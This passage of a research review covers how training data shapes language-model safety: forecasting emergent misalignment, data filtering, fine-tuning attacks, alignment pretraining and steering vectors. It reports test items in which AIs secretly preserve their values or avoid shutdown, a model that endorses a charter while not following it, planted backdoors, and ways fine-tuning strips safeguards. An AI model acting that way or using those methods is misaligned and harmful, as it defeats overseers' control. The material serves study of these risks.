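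To find out which failures emerged, they gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, both before and after fine-tuning. In one question about flattery, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments and asks whether this is a smart move. One option enthusiastically agrees, and the other three don't. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the bad options significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless data would have caused.

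The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two cases where the failure emerged, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two where it didn't. Of the four possible pairs of a failure and a non-failure, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score depends only on the order, so a forecaster can do well even if its probabilities are all far too high.

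The final test had 426 questions about the five most capable target models and about datasets that the forecaster had not trained on. These are the main results:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the structured forecaster's four signals | 0.785 |
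| Structured forecaster | 0.801 |

Even capable frontier models could not reliably forecast a target model's behaviour from its training data. The forecasters, which were separate from the 17 target models, could read 100 training examples and knew how the target model had behaved before training. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked directly, scoring 0.653. On a balanced set where half of the failures emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51 per cent, which is no better than chance.

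### How the structured forecaster works

Chen, Lee and colleagues did better by splitting the task into four measurements:

- α, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure
- B, how strongly the dataset pushes towards whichever failure it favours most
- b, how often the target model already chose the bad option before training

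GPT-5 looks through the dataset with search and sampling tools, typically reading 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on anything corrupting. A reader model then scores the report for each failure mode, which gives γ and B. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the four numbers into a probability p:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

The weights w₀ to w₄ come from earlier runs on the 12 weaker target models. The forecaster never trains the target model on the new data.

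In the final test, failures emerged in about 22 per cent of the 426 cases, or roughly 94. Pairing each of these with each of the 332 cases where no failure emerged gives about 31,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.801 means that the forecaster ranked the failure case higher in about 25,000 of them.

The structured forecaster's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A constant forecast of 22 per cent would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast, although its ranking was nearly as good as the structured forecaster's.

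The forecaster's assessment of a dataset depends mostly on B, which measures the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. Across datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The forecaster is therefore better described as a detector of generally corrupting datasets than as a way to predict which fault a dataset will cause. This fits the idea that emergent misalignment strengthens a broad character rather than a single habit.

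Chen, Lee and colleagues also found that the dataset explained more of the variation than the target model did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Domingues and colleagues, whose models reacted very differently to the same data. The choice of datasets probably explains part of the discrepancy. Domingues and colleagues used only datasets known to cause problems, whereas about a quarter of the datasets in the forecasting test were harmless controls or unaltered conversations, and including such data makes the differences between datasets larger. Reading the data may be a good way to separate bad datasets from ordinary ones, but a much less reliable way to predict how badly a bad dataset will affect a given model.

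### From warnings to better data

Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecaster's report to help filter training data, by giving it to a classifier that decides which examples to remove. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training collection, all of which had passed OpenAI's content moderation. On multiple-choice questions, the four models trained on the filtered conversations showed the least added misalignment, or tied for the least, compared with no filtering, an ordinary classifier and removing half the data at random. Results were mixed when the comparison was with randomly removing the same number of examples.

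The benefit was also unclear in open-ended conversation. The team used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. For GPT-4.1, filtering with the forecasts reduced the added misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, but the margins of error overlapped. Concerning behaviour decreased only in the longest conversations, which had 30 turns. This result is weaker than the one on multiple-choice questions, but it matters more because people use assistants in conversation.

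The method requires disclosure of the fine-tuning data and the target model's answers to some questions, but not open licences or the model's weights. It worked on GPT-4.1, whose weights are closed, as well as on a model with 9 billion parameters. A large company could therefore give an outside forecaster its fine-tuning data in confidence and get much the same check as a small open developer. But the forecaster has to know which failures to ask about, and nobody has tested the method on reinforcement learning.

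Every dataset in the test had about 1,000 examples. The fine-tuning data for the larger Apertus has 3.8 million, and the German Commons has nearly 36 million documents. Reading a sample works well when bad examples are common. The lowest share that the team injected into the real conversations was 10 per cent, and at that share 150 random examples will include about 15 bad ones. If 250 documents in the German Commons were poisoned, a random sample of 150 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them.

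## Are small models with restricted data easier to align?

A developer can try to improve a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, even without being able to predict the behaviour from that data. People who favour small models with restricted data claim that leaving text out makes a model safer and, separately, that a model with few parameters is easier to correct. Leaving text out can only make a model safer if the rule for excluding it relates to safety. The rules used for Comma, and many of those used for Apertus, concern rights and consent instead.

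### What a licence filter lets through

Restricting a corpus to openly licensed text does not remove dangerous or hateful content, because a licence only covers who may copy a text. Scientists publish a lot of research under open licences, including research on disease, so the corpus can contain material that a safety filter would remove.

Filtering data by licence does not remove a subject such as medicine, as *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) incidentally shows. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of a web corpus that a classifier rated most medical and trained models on the rest. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on medical papers to restore the missing ability. Those papers came from the Common Pile, the openly licensed corpus used to train Comma. A developer who wanted Comma to know less about medicine, or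 about viruses, would need a second filter on top of the licence filter.

A different problem with public-domain text is that models trained on it can reproduce the prejudices of its period. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. Given the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", the middle model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the largest invented population statistics about foreign Jews.

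That prompt invites prejudice, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings on the largest model. About 12 per cent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests that roughly one in a hundred of all the continuations was prejudiced, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be two or three times higher or lower. Five modern language models judged an earlier batch by the same written criterion, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest, so a developer could not simply rely on a model to do the filtering. A model trained on the old newspapers in the German Commons may well pick up similar attitudes.

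### Filtering for hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. They targeted knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, such as how laboratories modify viruses.

A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strict filter removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder filter sent flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a small classifier and kept those the classifier rated harmless. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered control's token count.

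A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss of general abilities.

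The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid this defence, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

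The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 at $2 an hour each. Getting good data would be a greater obstacle for an attacker than the computing cost, because the original text and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Glarou and Jaggi's results look far worse for filtering. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tested a stronger method, which adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step on the removed medical text in the reverse direction, so that its loss on that text goes up instead of down. These are the results, in millions of tokens:

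| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model caught up after training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood training on 3,000 times as much text. This is probably partly because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and layout, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a particular virus, it has to have learned the relevant fact.

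Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 in the largest model and barely affected the model's performance on general text. The work is still tiny. By the formula C = 6ND, training on 2.09 million tokens would take a single H100 processor about half a minute.

### Checking that excluded knowledge is absent

It is hard to know whether a filter has removed everything about a subject as broad as biology. A cutoff date is a clearer boundary, because nobody in 1918 could write about the Berlin Wall. Models trained only on text from before a certain year are therefore a good test of whether leaving knowledge out of the training data keeps a model from learning it.

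Even a date cutoff is difficult to enforce. Library catalogues dated all of Kocur's scanned documents to 1918 or earlier, yet 331 documents in the collection mentioned Hitler. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, some of them duplicates, and published the list. A later check still found 90 works from after 1918, mostly newer translations of older books. Kocur estimates that the known remaining post-1918 text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus. Even the lower figure is about 2.7 million tokens, more than it took to restore medical text in any of Glarou and Jaggi's models. The later text seems to have done little harm in Kocur's case, perhaps because new translations of old novels contain few modern facts.

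Kocur then measured how well the models predicted 14 terms from the period and 14 from after 1918, each in its own sentence. The scores are in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly a letter. A score of 1 means the model gave each correct byte a probability of one half on average, and a score of 4 means one sixteenth.

| Model | Parameters | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million | 0.89 | 3.95 |
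| Bielik (modern Polish) | 1.6 billion | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 (modern Polish) | 124 million | 1.50 | 1.22 |

Kocur had used some of the later terms to decide which documents to remove, which could have exaggerated the gap. But 14 new terms that Kocur had not used for filtering, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and laser, scored almost the same, at 4.00.

This is good evidence that the later vocabulary is missing, but weaker evidence about ideas made of familiar parts. The model's loss on the Polish for "Second World War" was only 0.73 bits per byte, since each word in the phrase was ordinary in 1900. A dangerous procedure may likewise combine steps that are each common knowledge, and a keyword filter would let those steps through. Kocur's models are also very small. Others have trained date-bounded models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which would better test whether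 a more capable model can work out what its corpus leaves out.

Removing knowledge from a corpus does not train models to indicate when they don't know something. When asked to complete sentences about later events, the model gave false answers with no sign of uncertainty. It described the fall of the Berlin Wall as a building collapse in 1896 that killed a crown prince, and wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669.

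### Why missing knowledge outlasts a refusal

Safety training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. To undo safety training, an attacker only needs examples of an assistant complying, which needn't cover the subject the attacker cares about. Twenty harmful examples were enough to undo Llama 2's. An attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the facts and teach them to the model.

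Anyone with a model's weights can do this kind of fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of published text models that users have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Zingg and colleagues conclude that training an open-weight model to resist attacks may not make it any more secure in the end. Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge after pretraining, hasn't solved the problem either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that a capability in a base model is "extremely hard to remove".

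Filtering is less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. When two groups removed toxic text from pretraining data, their safety-trained models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it. A model may even need to see some toxic text to recognise and avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for narrower topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is particularly difficult for computer security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

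Missing knowledge can also come back without any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Models of biological sequences have a similar weakness. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers improved some risky abilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA, by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data.

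Disclosure makes the safety gained by filtering training data harder to keep. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, but they published the filter's code and started from a public corpus, so someone could run the filter and collect what it rejects. A closed developer can use the same filter without giving attackers this easy way to find the documents.

### Text about AI

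Web corpora contain novels about murderous computers and papers about models that deceive their testers. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI assistant might behave as the AIs in the text do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The control model trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus a small set of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the data. In one set, AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well and the text explained why.

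The test had 4,174 questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The bad option always offered something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The team produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions, and none for the remaining 1,503. This is how often the models chose the bad option before post-training:

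| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both was about as good as adding alone. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for restricting data and much stronger support for choosing what to add. Filtering by licence would not reliably remove bad examples or add good ones. The added text also came from other language models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Google, so using it reintroduces the documentation gap found in much post-training data.

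The control's rate of 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from picking at random between two options. The control may therefore have had no strong leaning either way, in which case the good examples created a preference instead of correcting a bad one.

Much of the benefit survived further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, based on Olmo 3's. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the control then chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the control. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

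Later tests have been less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the method on a model similar to o4-mini. Training on documents about misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Anthropic, however, trained on documents about Claude's constitution and found improvements that lasted through reinforcement learning.

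Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

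The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. An auditor who had read all the documents about the charter, or had asked the model about its principles, would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly. The useful information to disclose here was a fairly small part of the fine-tuning data.

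The models also often failed to apply principles that were only described to them in training. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on text about the other two raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' paper, now says that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training.

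### Post-training in Apertus and Olmo 3

Developers still do most alignment in post-training. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning in 149 languages, excluding data with overly restrictive licences. They then divided preference training by subject, and on ordinary topics they favoured the answers that scored highest for general quality.

Political and moral questions need different treatment when people disagree about what a good answer would be. The team used a classifier to pick out ideologically sensitive prompts, and took the Swiss AI Charter, a published statement of values, as the standard for answering them. Because the charter is public, outsiders can see which values the developers had in mind and object to them. Publishing the charter doesn't guarantee that the model follows it, as the clerk experiment shows.

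The Apertus team ran standard safety benchmarks and wrote its own test covering nine categories of harm, from enabling discrimination to responding badly to someone at risk of self-harm. The team found faults in some existing safety tests, including one that wrongly marked a response as toxic. It warns that the models may invent facts, produce toxic text or otherwise behave unsafely, and says nobody should deploy them without "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

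Tice and colleagues reused Olmo 3's data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and they could count what it contained because Ai2 had published it. About 150,000 of its 2.15 million conversations concerned safety, as did 26,000 of its 270,000 preference pairs. Most of this safety material dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, and little of it with deception or the pursuit of power. That mismatch gave the team a plausible explanation for why their best model got slightly worse after post-training, whereas with a closed model they could only have guessed.

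Ai2 has tested both families on following instructions, which is one part of alignment. IFEval and IFBench check whether an answer obeys requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | Published | 70.4 | 26.0 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | Published | 85.3 | 57.7 |
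| Olmo 2 | 32 billion | Published | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | Published | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | Undisclosed | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | Undisclosed | 85.4 | 31.3 |

Much of Olmo 3.1's lead probably comes from its extended reinforcement learning, which included tasks of this kind. Neither parameter count nor disclosure explains the ranking. With good post-training, a developer can evidently make a fully open model of moderate size follow instructions better than some larger models. These scores don't show which model is safer, because a model that follows every instruction precisely will also follow harmful ones.

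### What small size makes easier and harder

The best argument for small models is that researchers can afford to experiment with them. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of theirs, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, and couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Some of the advantage is therefore gone by 7 billion parameters. But they found that adding the good examples only in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15 per cent of the time with the short stage and 13 per cent with the examples added throughout. At the same training speed, the short stage would take about 36 GPU-hours, which many groups could afford to repeat.

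This kind of further training requires a model that researchers can download and retrain, but it doesn't require openly licensed or published training data. For example, Baines and colleagues ran many of their tests on Gemma models, whose training data is undisclosed.

Some evidence suggests, however, that small models respond less well to correction. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on up to 50 million tokens about their charter, with no effect on the model's choices. The same method worked on the versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more of this text in some runs, so the difference may not be due to size alone, but the result suggests that a small model may not learn to follow a principle from text describing it.

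Selectively removing knowledge also seems to get easier as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppression tripled the attacker's work at 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 at 1.03 billion. They suggest that a small model takes longer to develop separate internal representations of medicine and other subjects, so damaging one also damages the others. Rathi and Radford likewise tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. Both experiments used models that are small by current standards.

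In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training lowered their smallest models' scores on standard tests but not those of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that alignment makes small models less capable, but it comes from an earlier generation of models and methods. More recently, Tice and colleagues' good examples reduced the average score on seven tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and filtering alone reduced it by about 1. These figures measure the effect of changing the training text, whereas Bai and colleagues measured the effect of preference training. Still, they suggest that developers can now do some alignment work on a model with 7 billion parameters without seriously reducing its capabilities.

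### Weak or aligned?

A model can do well on a safety test because it is unable to do the harmful task. Open-1B, which scores no better than guessing on academic questions, would be little help to someone planning an attack. This inability is a form of safety, and it may be the most dependable form available for a model whose weights anyone can download. But it lasts only while the model stays weak, and the model has no tendency to refuse if someone supplies the missing ability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, answered questions about biological threats once they were given the right abstract.

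Removing knowledge from a model also hurts people with good reasons to ask for it. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of their models' training data, the models also got worse at biology, which the filter wasn't meant to remove. A nurse who asks such a model about the maximum dose of a painkiller may get a confident wrong answer, which is worse than a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that run models on their own computers could avoid this by training the model without the dangerous knowledge, then letting trusted users connect it to a database that contains it. A developer who publishes the weights can't control who connects the model to such a database.

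Testing alignment requires a situation in which the model can do the wrong thing and has an incentive to. Baines and colleagues created one by raising the price of the crew that the charter required. The model whose fine-tuning examples fitted both rules kept choosing that crew as the price rose, while the model that had seen the 164 conflicting examples switched away from it. Such a test requires a model that can read the bids and work out which crew is cheaper. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their own models couldn't manage the longer tasks that a realistic test would involve, so their results show which action a model prefers in hypothetical scenarios, not what it would do.

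## Do findings from small open models hold for frontier systems?

Few people worry that a 6.9-billion-parameter research model will do serious harm. Experiments on such a model matter mainly if the results also hold for frontier systems, which outsiders can't retrain or examine internally. Some researchers therefore value small open models chiefly as proxies for frontier systems. A proxy can be useful even if nobody would trust it as an assistant, so these researchers can accept much of what sceptics say about openness and safety.

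This argument holds only if open and closed models are alike in the relevant ways. In the Open Source Initiative's *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Stefan Baack gives three reasons why they are. Open projects copied early work by companies that were less secretive at the time. For example, the research group EleutherAI built the Pile to replicate GPT-3's training data. Large companies also keep open tools compatible with their own systems so they can use what others build. And companies trying to catch up with the American leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, publish methods that open projects can adopt. Open and closed models may be becoming less alike, though. Kasia Odrozek, the other speaker, said developers now rarely share large pretraining datasets.

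A proxy for a frontier model has to be small enough to experiment on, and its developer has to publish the weights and, for many experiments, the data. Open licences don't make it a better proxy, and restricting the data may well make it a worse one. Frontier developers almost certainly rely heavily on ordinary web text, and a model trained on nineteenth-century newspapers resembles their models less than Olmo does. Someone choosing a proxy would therefore tend to prefer Olmo to Comma, although Comma's restricted data would make it the better choice for someone worried about copyright.

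### A duty to publish small copies

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) proposed that the law should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it one to three months later, as a better proxy. The analog would have a similar architecture, the same training data and objectives, and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters. The developer would also distil the frontier model into the analog, training the small model to imitate the large one. The size range is wide so that outsiders can't work out how big the frontier model is.

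The developer would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, along with the training scripts or equivalent documentation, but would describe the training data only in general terms. The model would be open-weight rather than fully open, so outsiders couldn't search its training data or retrain it with a suspect source removed.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the company Martian, estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters:

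| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distilling the frontier model into it | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting the weights for three years | None | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

They put this at about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks far too low if the analog trains on the same data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens (C = 6ND), so a model with 5 per cent of the parameters and the same number of tokens needs 5 per cent of the compute. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours to train on 15 trillion tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 690,000 for the same text. That is 120 times the 5,700 in the table. At the table's price of $12.29 an hour, it would cost $8.4 million.

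Upadhyay and colleagues reply that the small model can share data annotation and training pipelines with the large one, but sharing them doesn't reduce the calculated cost. A large company could afford the higher figure. Spending only $92,759, however, would train the small model on less than 1 per cent of a corpus that size, so the two models would no longer have the same data.

Upadhyay and colleagues also answer two other objections, that the release could enable misuse and that it could reduce revenue. Developers would run a security evaluation before release, and the size cap would keep the analog too weak to compete with the frontier model. They admit that the rule might draw attention away from other safety policies, and that some behaviours might appear only at frontier scale.

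Their evidence that such releases help research is Meta's Llama family. They count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama to develop attacks, defences or interpretability tools, and report that several of the results later carried over to closed models. This is a good argument for publishing weights. But Meta didn't make Llama as a small copy of a closed system, so these studies don't show how well such a copy would represent the original.

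### Plan A: bringing researchers to the data

Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a very different proposal, Plan A, in 2026. Chen and colleagues describe it as publishing training data but not weights, which would be roughly the reverse of an analog release. However, its transparency supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends a version that would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public but keep the weights and "significant fractions of the training data" inside the datacentres.

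Outsiders would instead work remotely on the datacentres' computers. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on checkpoints of frontier models, with the same access as the company's own researchers. They could also ask an AI to search the internal records and write a short report. To prevent theft of the weights, all outgoing information would be limited to a total of about 1 megabyte a second. At four bytes a token, copying out a corpus the size of Apertus's would take nearly two years, even if the rules allowed it.

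An analog would give researchers full control over a model smaller than the frontier systems they want to understand. Plan A would give them only limited access, but to frontier systems themselves, so their findings would not have to transfer from a smaller model. That would make it more informative about any behaviour that changes with scale. Plan A is also much harder to bring about. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together.

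The supplement also acknowledges drawbacks. It very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under its preferred version, compared with 47 per cent if auditors filtered what left the datacentres. Companies might also avoid research on their models' misbehaviour if they could not keep embarrassing results private. Until something like Plan A exists, outsiders mostly have to rely on proxies, and how much they can learn from them depends on the kind of finding.

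### Data effects on average loss

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changing the training corpus affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten corpora, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from methods that select text useful for particular tasks. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets. If the losses of small and large models are highly correlated across corpora, small models can be used to predict which corpora will give a large model a low loss.

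Each model was trained on tokens in proportion to its parameters, so training compute (C = 6ND, where N is parameters and D is tokens) grew with the square of model size. The main comparison was between models with 57 million parameters and models with 760 million, which are 13 times larger and needed about 175 times more compute.

On four of the six tests, the losses of the small and large models were highly correlated across the corpora. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD, a reading test, and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, especially for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the largest.

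Small models could be informative about a task even when they were bad at it. On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common-sense reasoning, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still correlated with those of the 760-million-parameter model. Loss can begin to fall long before a model starts picking the right answer. This is encouraging for people who want to study a frontier developer's choice of data without training a capable model.

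Predictions about single questions were less dependable. The small and large models' losses moved together on most HellaSwag questions, but on fewer SQuAD questions. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy they tried did much better than choosing at random, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Good correlations across whole corpora therefore don't guarantee that a tiny model can choose the best documents.

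Their results on data attribution come from image classifiers. They used TRAK, the random-projection method, to estimate how training images affected a large classifier, but computed the estimates on smaller proxy models. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the proxy was 1,000 times smaller. Both scores are low, so the estimates were weak even when computed on the large classifier itself. The same result has not yet been shown for language models.

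By C = 6ND, training the larger Apertus model took about 90,000 times as much compute as training the largest language model in this study, and Apertus is itself well behind the frontier. The ten corpora also differed greatly from one another, so an auditor worried about a few hundred documents can't learn much from an experiment that replaces Wikipedia with something else.

For questions like these, using the same data matters more than using a similar model. Experiments on Olmo can show the effect of removing one of Olmo's sources, but not what a secret source does to a frontier model. An analog trained on the frontier developer's data would show the combined effect of that data, but outsiders couldn't separate the effects of individual sources without the corpus. The developer could separate them by training several analogs, each without a different source, and publishing them.

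### Mechanisms inside the model

A more ambitious hope is that researchers can find how a small model represents something, such as toxicity or refusal, and use the finding on a large model. The best evidence concerns steering vectors. At each layer, a model turns its input into a list of numbers, x. A researcher finds a second list, W, that corresponds to some behaviour, and adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

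x′ = x + αW

Here α sets the strength. A well-chosen W makes the model more or less likely to show that behaviour. A vector from one model usually won't fit another, because larger models generally use longer vectors.

Lee, Weber and colleagues found a simple way to translate the vectors in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025). It relies on the lists of numbers that a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) sets out the procedure:

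1. Choose 100,000 tokens at random, and look up the small model's list sᵢ and the large model's list tᵢ for each.
2. Find the matrix T that best turns the first kind of list into the second, by making Σ‖Tsᵢ − tᵢ‖² as small as possible.
3. Multiply the small model's steering vector by T, and add αTW to the large model's activity.

Steering vectors can transfer between models because tokens with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a model stores for each token) in one model tend to have similar embeddings in the other. Lee, Weber and colleagues took seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters and translated them for use in a model with 8 billion. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the translated vectors had almost the same effect at each strength as vectors made for the larger model. Embeddings were also arranged similarly in models of up to 70 billion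 parameters, but that is weaker evidence than steering a model of that size.

An earlier paper, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), describes a related method for learning to steer GPT-2 Large and transferring the result to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. The 2025 paper on self-verification used Lee, Weber and colleagues' method to move a vector from a model trained for one reasoning task to a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

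Upadhyay's team, which includes Narmeen Oozeer, reports that it planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that almost stopped the backdoor from working. The team then trained a small network to translate the vector for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The backdoor had worked nearly every time in those models, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5 per cent of the time. Translated vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of vectors made for the larger model.

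Upadhyay and colleagues say each of these successes cost less than $80 in computing. But their inference that a vector found in a 1-billion-parameter model should also work at 700 billion goes well beyond these results. The table compares the ranges researchers have covered, including the earlier poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| What carried over | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio |
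|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the corpus on average loss | 57 million | 760 million | 13 |
| Steering away from a backdoor | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6 |
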